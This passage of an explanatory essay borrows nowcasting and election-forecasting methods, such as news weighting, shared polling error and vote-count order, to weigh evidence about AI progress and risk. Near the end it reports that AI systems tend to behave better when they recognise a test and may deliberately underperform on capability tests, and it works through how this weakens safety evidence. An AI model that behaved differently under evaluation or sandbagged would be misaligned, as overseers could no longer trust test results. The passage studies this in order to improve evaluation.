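The field study often has an earlier reference date than the benchmark. Suppose it covers the previous generation of models, whose uplift has a correlation of 0.8 with that of the new generation. Suppose also that the forecaster started with the same belief about both generations. After seeing the benchmark score, the forecaster should expect the study to show 0.8. A result of 0.4 is then news of only −0.4. Its weight for the new models is 0.43, so the estimate falls to 0.83 instead of 0.6. An old study can still change an estimate of the present,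 but the faster AI changes, the lower this correlation will be and the less the study should count.

### Splitting a revision into its causes

Several figures often come out at once. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, derived a formula that divides the resulting change in the forecast among them. If $\Omega$ stands for everything known before the releases, then

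$$\text{forecast revision} = \sum_j \delta_j \big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid \Omega]\big).$$

Each term is a weight $\delta_j$ multiplied by the news in one release. The field study has only one term, 2/3 × (−0.6) = −0.4.

If a figure matches its prediction, the forecast doesn't change, even if the figure looks dramatic. *Nowcasting Real Economic Activity in the Euro Area* (Basselier, de Antonio Liedo and Langenus, 2022) adds that a falling indicator can be good news if the model predicted a larger fall. In AI, a record benchmark score should lower a forecaster's estimate if they had expected a higher record. To apply the formula, the forecaster has to write down a prediction before each release, because it is hard to reconstruct one honestly afterwards.

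The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes such a breakdown every week. On 7 July 2023, for example, the nowcast fell by 0.6 percentage points because of disappointing manufacturing surveys and trade data, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The formula leaves out corrections to old figures and changes to the model, so the bank counts these separately. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, attribute 9.4% of the nowcast's movement in 2017–2019 to data revisions and 6.3% to new parameter estimates. An AI forecaster could keep a similar account, in which the shorter doubling time that METR reported after changing its test tasks in January 2026 would count as a revision, not as news about models.

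Evidence that arrives often can still contribute little. Bańbura and colleagues replayed the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, with a model that included daily financial data. The largest single downgrade came in mid-October, with the industrial production figure for September. Stock prices and interest rates also produced large surprises, but their direction changed from day to day. Daily data accounted for only 8% of the total fall in uncertainty. Bańbura and colleagues mention another team that used a larger set of financial series and found them useful, so the question isn't settled.

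### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second benchmark comes out before the field study and also gives a score of 2 with an error variance of 1. If the two benchmarks' errors were independent, the second score would be news of 1 with a weight of one third, and the estimate would rise from 1 to 1.33.

But if both tests consist of short programming tasks with clear answers, they will probably overstate or understate real usefulness together. Let the correlation between their errors be 0.8. The average of the two scores is still 2, but the error variance of that average is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.9, where independent errors would have given 0.5. The estimate should therefore be

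$$2 \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.9} \approx 1.05.$$

The second benchmark barely changes the estimate because the forecaster could have predicted its result. After a score of 2 on the first test, the forecaster should predict 1.8 on the second, since the first score makes it more likely both that the models are useful and that tests of this type overstate their usefulness. The actual score is only 0.2 higher than predicted, and that difference gets a weight of 0.26. If the second score had been 1, the estimate should have fallen to 0.79. A forecaster who assumed independent errors would have predicted exactly 1 and so would not have lowered the estimate.

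Double counting also makes people too confident. The forecaster who assumed independence believes the variance is 0.33 when it is 0.47, and so gives the field study too little weight. The study's result of 0.4 lowers that forecaster's estimate to 0.80, but the correct estimate is 0.63.

Giannone and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two blocks of data move in perfect step, so the one released second adds no information. Yet their own model assumes that the errors peculiar to each series are uncorrelated, which seems to invite double counting. They argue that these errors mostly average out in a large dataset, as long as the correlation between them is weak. To limit double counting further, the New York Fed's model has a separate factor for surveys, so that a mood common to all the surveys isn't mistaken for a change in the whole economy. Almuzara and colleagues also dropped the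 capacity utilisation series because it largely duplicates industrial production. AI forecasters have far fewer series than economists, and many of theirs test similar programming and mathematical skills, so they probably can't rely on the errors averaging out.

### Early surveys against later measurements

Economists distinguish soft data, such as surveys of managers about whether orders are rising, from hard data, such as measured factory output. Hard data follow GDP more closely but arrive later. To find out which helped more, Giannone and colleagues replayed 1995 to 2004, adding data in 15 blocks a month in the order they were normally released.

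The block that reduced uncertainty most contained the Philadelphia Fed survey, which gave the first information about the current month, and two housing series. Industrial production did not improve accuracy, because earlier releases had already made it predictable. The nowcast did not outperform a simple assumption of constant growth until the employment report arrived in the second month of the quarter. The replay's one weakness was that it used figures as they stood in March 2005, after years of correction. Bańbura and colleagues later repeated the exercise for 1995–2010 with 24 series, mostly using the figures available on each date. A version of their model restricted to hard data was still less accurate than the full model throughout the quarter.

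Bańbura and Rünstler (2011) found in *A look into the factor model black box* that surveys and financial data added important information about euro-area GDP, but only when the analysis accounted for these data being published earlier than others. An analyst who compares complete historical series would conclude that the surveys were nearly redundant.

Basselier and colleagues tried to separate the advantage of being early from the advantage of being informative. They collected 34 series for the euro area and several of its members from the original press releases, and nowcast each quarter from 2006 to early 2015. As the data came in, the typical error (the root mean squared error) fell by 0.34 percentage points of quarterly growth, to 0.22. A survey of manufacturing purchasing managers influenced the nowcast most, and industrial production came fifth. They then recalculated each series'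 influence as if hard data came out with no delay. Industrial production became much more important, but among the highest-ranked series the surveys together still had more influence than the hard data. One suggested reason is that surveys are forward-looking and cover more of the economy.

Consumer confidence surveys come out as promptly as business surveys, but none of them moved the nowcast significantly, so early publication alone did not make a series influential. The forecasts got worse when Basselier and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked series, so the lower-ranked ones were still worth including.

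### Two kinds of revision

BEA also revises the official figure. It put growth in the second quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 3.0%, then 3.3%, then 3.8% (BEA, 2025). Its first estimate for the fourth quarter was 1.4%, which it lowered to 0.7% (BEA, 2026) and then to 0.5% (BEA, 2026). The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 rose by half a point to 2.1% in its third version, mainly because imports were lower than first estimated (BEA, 2026).

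A revision can either add information that nobody had when the agency made its first estimate or remove a measurement error, such as one caused by an unrepresentative sample. If it adds information, the first estimate was the best available and doesn't help predict which way the revision will go. If it removes an error, the first estimate was the truth plus that error, so an unusually high estimate will tend to be revised down and an unusually low one up.

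In *News or Noise?*, the economists Mankiw and Shapiro tested which description fitted early US figures for gross national product, a close relative of GDP. By "news" they mean revisions that add information, which differs from the nowcasters' use of the word. They could not forecast the revisions, so they concluded that the agency was using its information efficiently. Its early figures were still very uncertain. If the first estimate showed no growth, there was an 80% chance that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%.

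The two kinds of revision call for different responses to an early figure. The forecaster in the example halved the benchmark score of 2 because it contained measurement error. If the 2 had instead been the best estimate of a careful analyst who started from the same belief and had already adjusted for that error, the forecaster should have adopted it unchanged, because halving it would have corrected for the same error twice. It is therefore worth finding out whether a published AI estimate already includes such an adjustment before adjusting it.

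Both kinds can affect the same figure in turn. Anesti, Galvão and Miranda-Agrippino (2018), in *Uncertain Kingdom*, studied UK GDP figures from 2006 to 2016. Other economic data, especially business surveys, helped to forecast the first revision. Later revisions mostly removed measurement error, and the other data did little to predict them. Even so, neither their model nor professional forecasters consistently did better than assuming no revision.

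Revisions also make it harder to judge a nowcast's accuracy. In a reconstruction by Almuzara and colleagues, the New York Fed's final nowcasts for the pre-pandemic period had a mean squared error of 1.3 against the first official figures and 2.1 against the third. AI forecasters who score themselves should therefore decide in advance which version of the data they will use.

### The pandemic and the gold rush

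The New York Fed started its weekly nowcast in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021. MNI's *NY Fed Nowcast Report Suspension* quotes the bank as blaming "uncertainty around the pandemic" and the resulting volatility in the data. The bank rebuilt the model and resumed publication in September 2023. The new version lets the typical size of shocks change over time, allows for one-off outliers, and includes an extra factor that is active only from March to September 2020.

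Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new model would have shown in 2020. On 3 April, the nowcast for the second quarter was −2.2% at an annual rate. Two weeks later, poor manufacturing surveys lowered it to −16.4%. When the April employment figures arrived in early May, it fell to −143.1%. The model's equations allow such a number, even though an economy can't shrink by more than 100%. The final nowcast was −36.6%, and the first official figure was −32.9%.

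The model showed a collapse more than three months before the first official figure, and Almuzara and colleagues, who built it, present the episode as evidence of its flexibility. Its uncertainty estimates were much worse. By the end of the quarter, the band meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time was only 2.8 points wide, and the error was 3.7 points, which put the outcome well outside it. For the third quarter, the band was 2.7 points wide and the error was 8.2 points. The test also favoured the model, because its designers already knew that a pandemic had happened and when its worst effects on the data had ended.

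The problems outlasted 2020. From the last quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2023, the mean squared error of the final nowcast was 7.7, compared with 1.3 before the pandemic. This means the typical error rose from about 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Waiting for more data no longer reliably improved the nowcast. The mean squared error was 8.0 two months before the official release, 6.5 one month before, and 7.7 the day before. For the first quarter of 2022, the model estimated growth of 4.1%, but the official figure was −1.4%.

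In early 2025 a different model, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow, went wrong because of gold imports. GDPNow is a nowcast that adds up the components of GDP, as the official method does. Imports are subtracted because the figures for spending and stocks of goods include products from abroad. An imported car normally adds as much to one of those figures as it subtracts through imports. Gold bars that investors ship to New York are an exception, and the official GDP accounts exclude them. *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025), published by the Atlanta Fed, reports that gold imports had recently run at \$1 billion to \$4 billion a month but reached almost \$34 billion in January 2025. The first trade report for that month didn't list gold separately, so the model subtracted it like any other import.

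| Estimate of US growth in the first quarter of 2025 | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| GDPNow, the week before the trade report | +2.3% |
| GDPNow, 28 February, after the trade report | −1.5% |
| GDPNow, 6 March | −2.4% |
| Goldman Sachs, 6 March | +1.3% |
| Bank of America, 7 March | +1.9% |
| New York Fed, mid-April | about +2.6% |
| GDPNow with gold removed, mid-April | −0.1% |
| GDPNow, final | −2.7% |
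| GDPNow with gold removed, final | −1.5% |
| First official figure, 30 April | −0.3% |

*A Comment on GDPNow* (Calculated Risk, 2025), a post on an economics blog, identified the problem within days. The surge in imports was new information, but GDPNow gave it the wrong weight because a relation between imports and GDP that held for cars and machinery didn't hold for gold. Calculated Risk's *Q1 GDP Tracking* (2025) collected the two banks' estimates, and Goldman's analysts had noticed that gold made up most of January's rise in imports. Swiss trade data also pointed to gold, and they often come out a week or more before the first US trade report. The Atlanta Fed's *The Switch Changing Conditions behind New GDPNow Model* (2025) reports that Swiss gold exports to the United States jumped to \$17.2 billion in January, from less than \$400 million a year earlier.

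The Atlanta Fed published a version without gold from 6 March and made it the standard model on 30 April. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) reports that the correction halved the model's final error, from 2.4 points to 1.2. Inventories, the stocks of unsold goods, were the largest cause of the remaining error. The model estimated that they added 0.30 points to growth, while BEA's figure was 2.25, partly because BEA had adjusted for the surge in imports in a way the monthly data didn't show. The New York Fed's higher nowcast, which Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025) put at about 2.6% in mid-April, was also wrong, by almost three points.

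Higgins found that GDPNow's final estimates missed the official figure by an average of 0.51 points from 2014 to 2019 and 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025. The second average uses the corrected model's result for the gold quarter, and would be about 0.72 with the old model's. Forecasts made 20 days before publication are now about as accurate as forecasts made 80 days before publication used to be. Higgins also found that nowcasts tend to be less accurate when professional forecasters disagree widely. The disagreement in spring 2025 implied errors almost a full point larger than the disagreement typical of 2014–2019. AI forecasters could likewise use the spread of expert opinion to help judge how wide their own ranges should be.

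### No final figure for catastrophic risk

Nowcasters can correct their models because official GDP figures are eventually published. The New York Fed's data start in 1985, so it has well over a hundred quarters for estimating how much weight to give a survey or an employment report. When a weight is wrong, the error shows within weeks. On 30 April, the Atlanta Fed could check which of its two models was closer to the official figure, even if BEA later revised that figure.

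Parts of the AI problem resemble this. Researchers can measure both a model's benchmark scores and its uplift in field studies. With enough of these paired measurements, a forecaster could estimate how well benchmark scores predict uplift and replace the invented error variances in the example with estimates from data. But there are still few such pairs, and each new generation of models may change the relation, as gold changed the relation between imports and GDP.

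Economists can eventually compare their estimates with published GDP, but no agency will ever publish the true probability that AI causes a catastrophe in 2027. A year without a catastrophe would be 99.9% likely if the risk were 0.1% and 90% likely if it were 10%, so it would favor the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. Forecasters therefore have to choose the weights that connect capability, uplift or near misses to catastrophe by argument and by comparison with other dangers. Two forecasters can agree on every measurement of AI systems and use the same formula, yet choose weights that give risk estimates a hundredfold apart, and no later release will show whose weights were better.

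## How election forecasters read polls and partial counts

Election forecasters also have to combine slow evidence with fast evidence. The economy in early summer is a rough guide to how Americans will vote in November, and hundreds of polls of uneven quality follow. On election night the votes start to arrive, often in an order that gives one candidate a misleadingly strong early count. The result is known within days or weeks, so forecasters' mistakes are unusually well documented.

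### Economic conditions first, polls later

A US presidential candidate needs a majority of the 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins there. *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (Linzer, 2013) therefore forecasts each state separately.

The model starts from what forecasters call the fundamentals: economic growth in the second quarter, the president's approval rating in June, and whether the president's party has already held office for two terms or more. From these and each state's previous result, Linzer derived an early forecast $h_i$ of the Democratic share in state $i$. It serves as the prior for election day, which is day $J$:

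$$\beta_{iJ} \sim N\big(\mathrm{logit}(h_i),\, s_i^2\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is support on the logit scale, which maps shares between 0 and 100% onto the whole number line. The analyst chooses $s_i$, the likely error of the early forecast. In the main 2008 example, $s_i$ is equivalent to between 5 and 6 percentage points in a close state.

A poll on an earlier day $j$ measures $\beta_{ij} + \delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is a temporary national swing, such as a boost after a party convention. The model sets this swing to zero on election day. A random walk links the days:

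$$\beta_{ij} \mid \beta_{i,j+1} \sim N\big(\beta_{i,j+1},\, \sigma_\beta^2\big).$$

In this random walk, each day's support equals the next day's plus a small random step. The walk runs backwards from election day because the fundamentals help predict the final vote, but not how support will change before then.

In a simplified example, the fundamentals give a candidate 52%, with a standard error of 4 points. Today's polls give 48%, with a standard error of 1 point, and opinion typically drifts by 0.3 points a day. With 100 days until the election, the drift comes to 3 points (0.3 × √100). The polls then have a variance of 10 (1 + 9) as a forecast of the result, compared with 16 for the fundamentals, so they get a weight of 16/26, or 62%, and the combined forecast is 49.5%. With four days left, the drift is only 0.6 points, the polls' weight is 92% and the forecast is 48.3%. An August poll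 gets less weight than one from last week for the same reason.

Linzer tested the model in hindsight on the state polls from the last six months of the 2008 campaign. Pollsters surveyed Indiana only six times between May and August, so the model filled the gaps using movement in other states. Forecasts from the fundamentals alone missed state results by an average of 2.6 points. Adding all the polls cut the average miss to 1.4 points, and the model got only Indiana wrong. Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks. Opinion was also much steadier than the polls, with 98% of the estimated daily changes within a state smaller than half a point.

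The uncertainty estimates were less accurate. Near election day, the ranges that should have contained 90% of state results contained fewer than 80%. Linzer had treated polls as simple random samples. He had also left out differences between polling firms because most firms had published too few polls to estimate them.

### Errors that polls share

Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, extended this approach for the *Economist*. In their model, the support that poll $i$ measures in state $s$ on day $t$ is

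$$\theta_i = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(\mu_{s,t} + \alpha_i + \zeta_i + \xi_s\big).$$

True opinion is $\mu_{s,t}$. The term $\alpha_i$ covers the poll's known features: which firm ran it, whether it was conducted by telephone or online, whether it covered all adults or only likely voters, and whether the firm corrected for the party mix of its sample. The term $\zeta_i$ covers errors specific to one poll. The last term, $\xi_s$, is an error shared by every poll in the state. Their July draft, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, explains that these shared errors are correlated across states, most strongly between states with similar voters and voting histories.

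Forecasters can estimate a firm's lean before the election by comparing it with other firms polling the same state in the same week. They can't estimate the shared error $\xi_s$ this way, because if every firm misses the same voters, the polls will agree with one another and all be wrong. Forecasters can only assume that a shared error of the usual size may be present. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) puts the average shared error at about 2 points. The paper explains that polling firms struggle to reach the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote.

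More polls don't reduce this error. If $n$ polls each have an independent error of size $e$ and a shared error of size $c$, the variance of their average is

$$c^2 + \frac{e^2}{n}.$$

Suppose a candidate averages 51% in 25 polls, each with an independent error of 3 points. A forecaster who ignores shared error would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points for the average and give the candidate a 95% chance of winning. Including a 2-point error shared by all the polls raises the standard error to 2.1 points and lowers the chance to 68%. A thousand more polls would raise that chance only to about 69%.

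Forecasters made almost exactly this mistake in 2016. Kennedy, Saad and colleagues (2018) report that published probabilities of a Hillary Clinton victory were at least 71% and typically about 90%. Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium gave 93%, based on an effective lead of 1.1 points and a shared error of less than 1 point. A single line of code set that error, and it had not seemed important in the spring. Wang later calculated that a shared error of 2 points would have given 68%.

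Linzer's model gave Donald Trump a 12% chance of winning, while the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him 29%. In a review on Votamatic, *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, Linzer points out that both expected Clinton to win the same states, but FiveThirtyEight trusted the polls less. Across all states, the polls had understated Trump's margin by an average of 5 points. Removing the two firms that supplied 29% of the polls made no real difference, so a few bad pollsters weren't the cause. The forecast from fundamentals was close to the national vote, and in May it gave Clinton only a 35% chance, which months of polls then raised.

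State-by-state probabilities can hide the risk of an error shared across states. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, according to *Chance*'s *Epic Fail?*. His chance of winning all three would have been 0.8% if the results were independent, but could have been as high as 16.5% if one shared error decided all of them.

Forecasters may know the usual size of the shared error, but they can't count on its direction. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) finds that polls leaned too far towards the Democrats from 2014 to 2024, though the miss was smaller in 2024 than in 2016 or 2020. Correcting for that pattern in the 2026 midterms would have made a forecast worse, because Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points and did better than expected in 18 of 22 Senate races. The usual miss since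 1998 has been 2.8 points. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five firms in six close Senate races and found that every error above 5 points understated the Democrats.

Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that the Silver Bulletin model's final forecast gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the Senate, while the *Economist*'s called it a coin flip. The Democrats won, which favours the 82% forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Judging forecasters takes many races, and states where forecasts share an error don't count as separate tests.

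Verdicts on the polls also varied with their timing and with what they measured. The day after the election, Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, called the polling error a major miss. A day later, Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail 'Great Night'* (2026) quoted a much kinder judgement from the *Guardian*, which stressed that the polls had correctly predicted a Democratic wave. By 13 November, with more votes counted, Morris ranked the miss as the fourth largest since 1998, behind 2016.

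### Who answers the poll

In mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points. After the first televised debate on 3 October, Romney led in nine of the twelve polls taken over the following week. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) investigated whether voters had really changed their minds.

In Pew Research Center polls, Obama's 51–42 lead in September became a 46–46 tie in October. The share of respondents who recalled voting for him in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Either people's memories had changed or a different mix of people was answering. Ordinary polls can't distinguish these explanations because each uses a new sample.

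Gelman and colleagues used a panel, surveying the same people repeatedly. They offered daily surveys on the Xbox gaming platform and analysed the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. The panel was 93% male and mostly under 30, but it was large enough for them to correct for this imbalance. They divided the electorate into cells, such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California. They then used a regression to estimate Obama's support in each cell and weighted the cells by their share of voters in 2008.

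When the cells used only demographics and state, Obama's support dropped 6 points in the four days after the debate, much as in the media polls. Adding party, ideology and 2008 vote reduced the drop to between 2 and 3 points. More than half of the apparent swing therefore came from a change in who answered, because Democrats were less willing to take the survey for about two weeks. Panelists had reported their party and past vote when they joined, so later changes of allegiance could not distort the correction. Only 0.5% of the panel switched from Obama to Romney around the debate, while 0.2% switched from Romney to Obama.

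A separate panel run by the research organisation RAND supported this result. RAND paid people two dollars per interview, and about 80% responded, compared with under 10% in Pew's polls. Obama's share of the two-party vote never fell below 51% in RAND's data, but it fell from 55% to 48% in Pew's. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) describes the same pattern in that year's election, when each party's supporters answered more polls just after their own convention.

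A measure may jump only because reporting has increased. Recorded AI incidents, for example, might rise only because journalists have started looking for them.

Correcting for this can also go too far. Gelman and colleagues acknowledged that people keen to answer a poll might also be keen to vote, though in 2012 the shortage of Democratic respondents had disappeared by the third debate. In 2026 enthusiasm probably mattered more. Keeter (2026) notes in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democrats were more likely to take surveys and more engaged in the election, yet the polls still understated their vote. Morris mainly blames the models pollsters used to identify likely voters, especially those that relied on past voting. In polls from Morris's own newsletter, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14,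 though Morris concedes that this check can't rule out every kind of non-response. If the diagnosis is right, many pollsters removed a real difference in turnout along with the noise.

### Votes that arrive in order

Suppose officials have counted 60% of the vote and candidate A leads B by 55 to 45. The remaining ballots are mostly postal votes from cities, and forecasters expect them to split 35 to 65. A's final share is then

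$$0.60 \times 55\% + 0.40 \times 35\% = 33\% + 14\% = 47\%.$$

A leads by 10 points now but loses by 6 in the final count. To reach 50%, A would need 42.5% of the remaining ballots. The result also depends on the estimate that 60% of ballots have been counted, which is uncertain because nobody knows the exact turnout yet. If officials had actually counted 80%, A would finish on 51% and win. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that declares winners in US elections, uses its own estimate of the total vote, and The Reflector notes that this estimate may change as results come in.

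Election-night models use results from places that have already reported to estimate the votes still missing. Bronner, Johri and Bowers (2020) describe how the *Washington Post* did this for turnout. A regression on past elections gives each precinct a starting estimate. As precincts report, the model adjusts the estimates for the remaining precincts based on how far the reported results differ from their starting estimates.

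Early results often come from small communities where more people vote in person, so their vote shares don't represent the rest of the vote. According to Stanford News (2021), the *Post*'s 2020 model measured how much the vote had shifted since 2016 in each county that had finished counting, then applied the same shift to similar counties. This accounts for each county's usual lean, but the forecast will still be wrong if counties that report late have shifted differently from those that report early. The 2024 version, which Cherian, Bronner and Candès describe in *Election modeling in 2024*, combined these shifts with a second model based on the counting process and gave a range for the result.

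Pennsylvania in 2020 closely resembled the example. Many Democrats had voted by post, and unlike Florida and some other states, Pennsylvania did not start counting those ballots before election day. Trump led by 675,000 votes early on Wednesday and declared victory. On Friday, Slodysko (2020) explained in *Why AP hasn't called Pennsylvania* that tens of thousands of votes were still uncounted. By late Saturday morning Biden was ahead by 34,243 votes, and AP called the state for him.

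About 62,000 postal ballots were still uncounted at that point, according to PBS's *Why the Associated Press called Pennsylvania for Biden*. Trump would have needed almost 78% of them to catch up, and Biden had won the overwhelming majority of the postal ballots counted so far. WITF's *Why AP called Pennsylvania for Democrat Joe Biden* (2020) adds that Biden led by 0.51 points and that AP expected his lead to stay above the 0.5-point threshold for an automatic recount.

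AP called a race only when the remaining ballots could not let the trailing candidate catch up, a much stricter standard than a probable win. AP and the television networks run separate decision desks with similar methods, and Generocity (2020) reports that CNN's Washington bureau chief denied any race to be first. The *Post* didn't use its model to call states. Its director of engineering told Axios that the tool was meant to show readers where things were heading (*The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome*, 2020).

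People who ignore the order in which votes are counted can mistake ordinary counting for fraud. *Blue Shift in 2020 Election* (2021) recounts testimony that sudden jumps in the totals early on the day after the election proved tampering, but it found that the number of votes reported after election night was similar to the number in 2016. In 2024, some people found it suspicious that Kamala Harris had 67 million votes when Biden had won 81 million four years earlier. A legal blog at Reason pointed out that Biden's total was final, while roughly 19.5 million ballots from 2024 were still uncounted.

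### Using these methods for AI

The order in which AI evidence arrives is also related to what it shows. Test results for released models come first, while companies may keep their strongest models private for months, so the missing results will tend to show greater capability than the published ones. A forecaster should estimate the missing results separately, as an election-night model does for uncounted postal votes.

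The problem of shared errors also applies to AI benchmarks, since many of them test similar skills. A forecaster should therefore set a minimum uncertainty that no number of such tests can reduce. The forecaster should also publish that minimum, because a small change in it can matter as much as it did in Wang's forecast.

Choosing the minimum is much harder for AI. Elections repeat and end on known dates, so researchers could compare polls with hundreds of results and estimate a typical shared error of 2 points. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such record. AP could call Pennsylvania because it knew roughly how many ballots were left to count. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many internal findings remain unpublished, so an AI forecaster can rarely show that the missing evidence is too small to change the answer.

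## Capability tests and deployment data on AI

Benchmark scores reach forecasters within days of a model's release, but a benchmark may stay useful for only a few months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test made of interactive puzzles. People could solve every puzzle, but the best AI models at the time scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to figures Mowshowitz published that month.

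A rise like this can come from steady progress. Suppose the odds that a model solves a typical puzzle start at 1 to 99 and triple every month. The score is 1% at the start, 45% after four months and 98.5% after eight. The odds keep tripling after that, but the score can rise by at most another 1.5 points. Anyone who watched only the score would think progress had begun suddenly and then stopped.

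A score near the ceiling also barely distinguishes strong models. After 12 months, the model in this example has a 98% chance of a perfect score on 100 puzzles. A model with ten times the odds of solving each puzzle has a 99.8% chance, so a perfect score favours the stronger model by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. Scores near zero are just as uninformative. A result under 1% in March 2026 couldn't show whether models were eight months or eight years from solving the test.

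Researchers can keep writing harder tests. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%. But each new test starts a new series with its own unit, so a forecaster can't add progress on one test to progress on the next.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on a single scale. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For the original version it used 170 tasks that took people between a few seconds and eight hours. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded at it. METR then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as

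$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon at 50% success, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $k$ is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Real curves are flatter than that. In February 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour, which implies a $k$ of about one half. (By early March the 50% figure was about 12 hours.) With a curve this flat, doubling a model's horizon raises its odds of success on any given task by only about 44%. Horizons can therefore grow quickly while people who give AI the same work every day notice much slower improvement.

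METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. Its first estimate was seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. METR had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the later update, points out that only six data points supported this. Version 1.1, in January 2026, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The new estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days, or growth of almost seven times a year.

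That revision also lowered METR's time-horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from nine minutes to four, more than two years after the model came out. A lower starting point makes the same later figures look like faster growth.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in the times humans take to complete tasks, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

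If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that possibility without more of METR's data. At the current doubling time, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon estimates shifts the predicted date for reaching a particular horizon by about five months.

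In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian replaces METR's straight-line relation with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes of human time, so tasks at the two ends of that range are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons while models were crossing that range probably overstated their improvement.

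In late 2026 the main difficulty is still the shortage of very long tasks. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess how long such tasks would take people. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update on public models. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

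The same update found that models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had found a similar contrast within programming. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around when "reasoning" models appeared, but not on the fourth, WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions.

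### Delays inside fast evidence

A benchmark score published on a model's release day may measure capabilities that the company has already been using internally for months. Brinsa singles out an especially useful date in Anthropic's records, the day a model became available to most of its staff. Plotting models by that date instead of their release date puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It would also show how long each public model had been helping to build its successor before its release.

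Early scores can also be too low because testers may need weeks to find the prompts, tools and amount of computing power that get the best results from a model. Researchers call this problem weak elicitation. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 differ by almost 30 points between a standard setup and an adapted one. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but the adapted one matters more for estimating the risk of misuse, since a determined attacker would also adapt the setup. Companies can also use far more computing power on each problem than the public can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose figure of 10,000 times as much.

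According to METR, AI systems typically know when they are being tested and choose to behave better during the test. This mainly affects tests of how a model behaves, but METR warns that capable models may also deliberately underperform in tests of ability, and it has built automated monitors to catch this.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a pass can be much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a safe model always passes a behaviour test, and an unsafe model fails 80% of the time when it believes the situation is real. A pass is then five times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises the test three times in four, and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 80% of the time, so a pass is only 1.25 times as likely from a safe model. In that case, the informative evidence comes from real use after release, and it arrives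 much more slowly.

### A simulation of late detection

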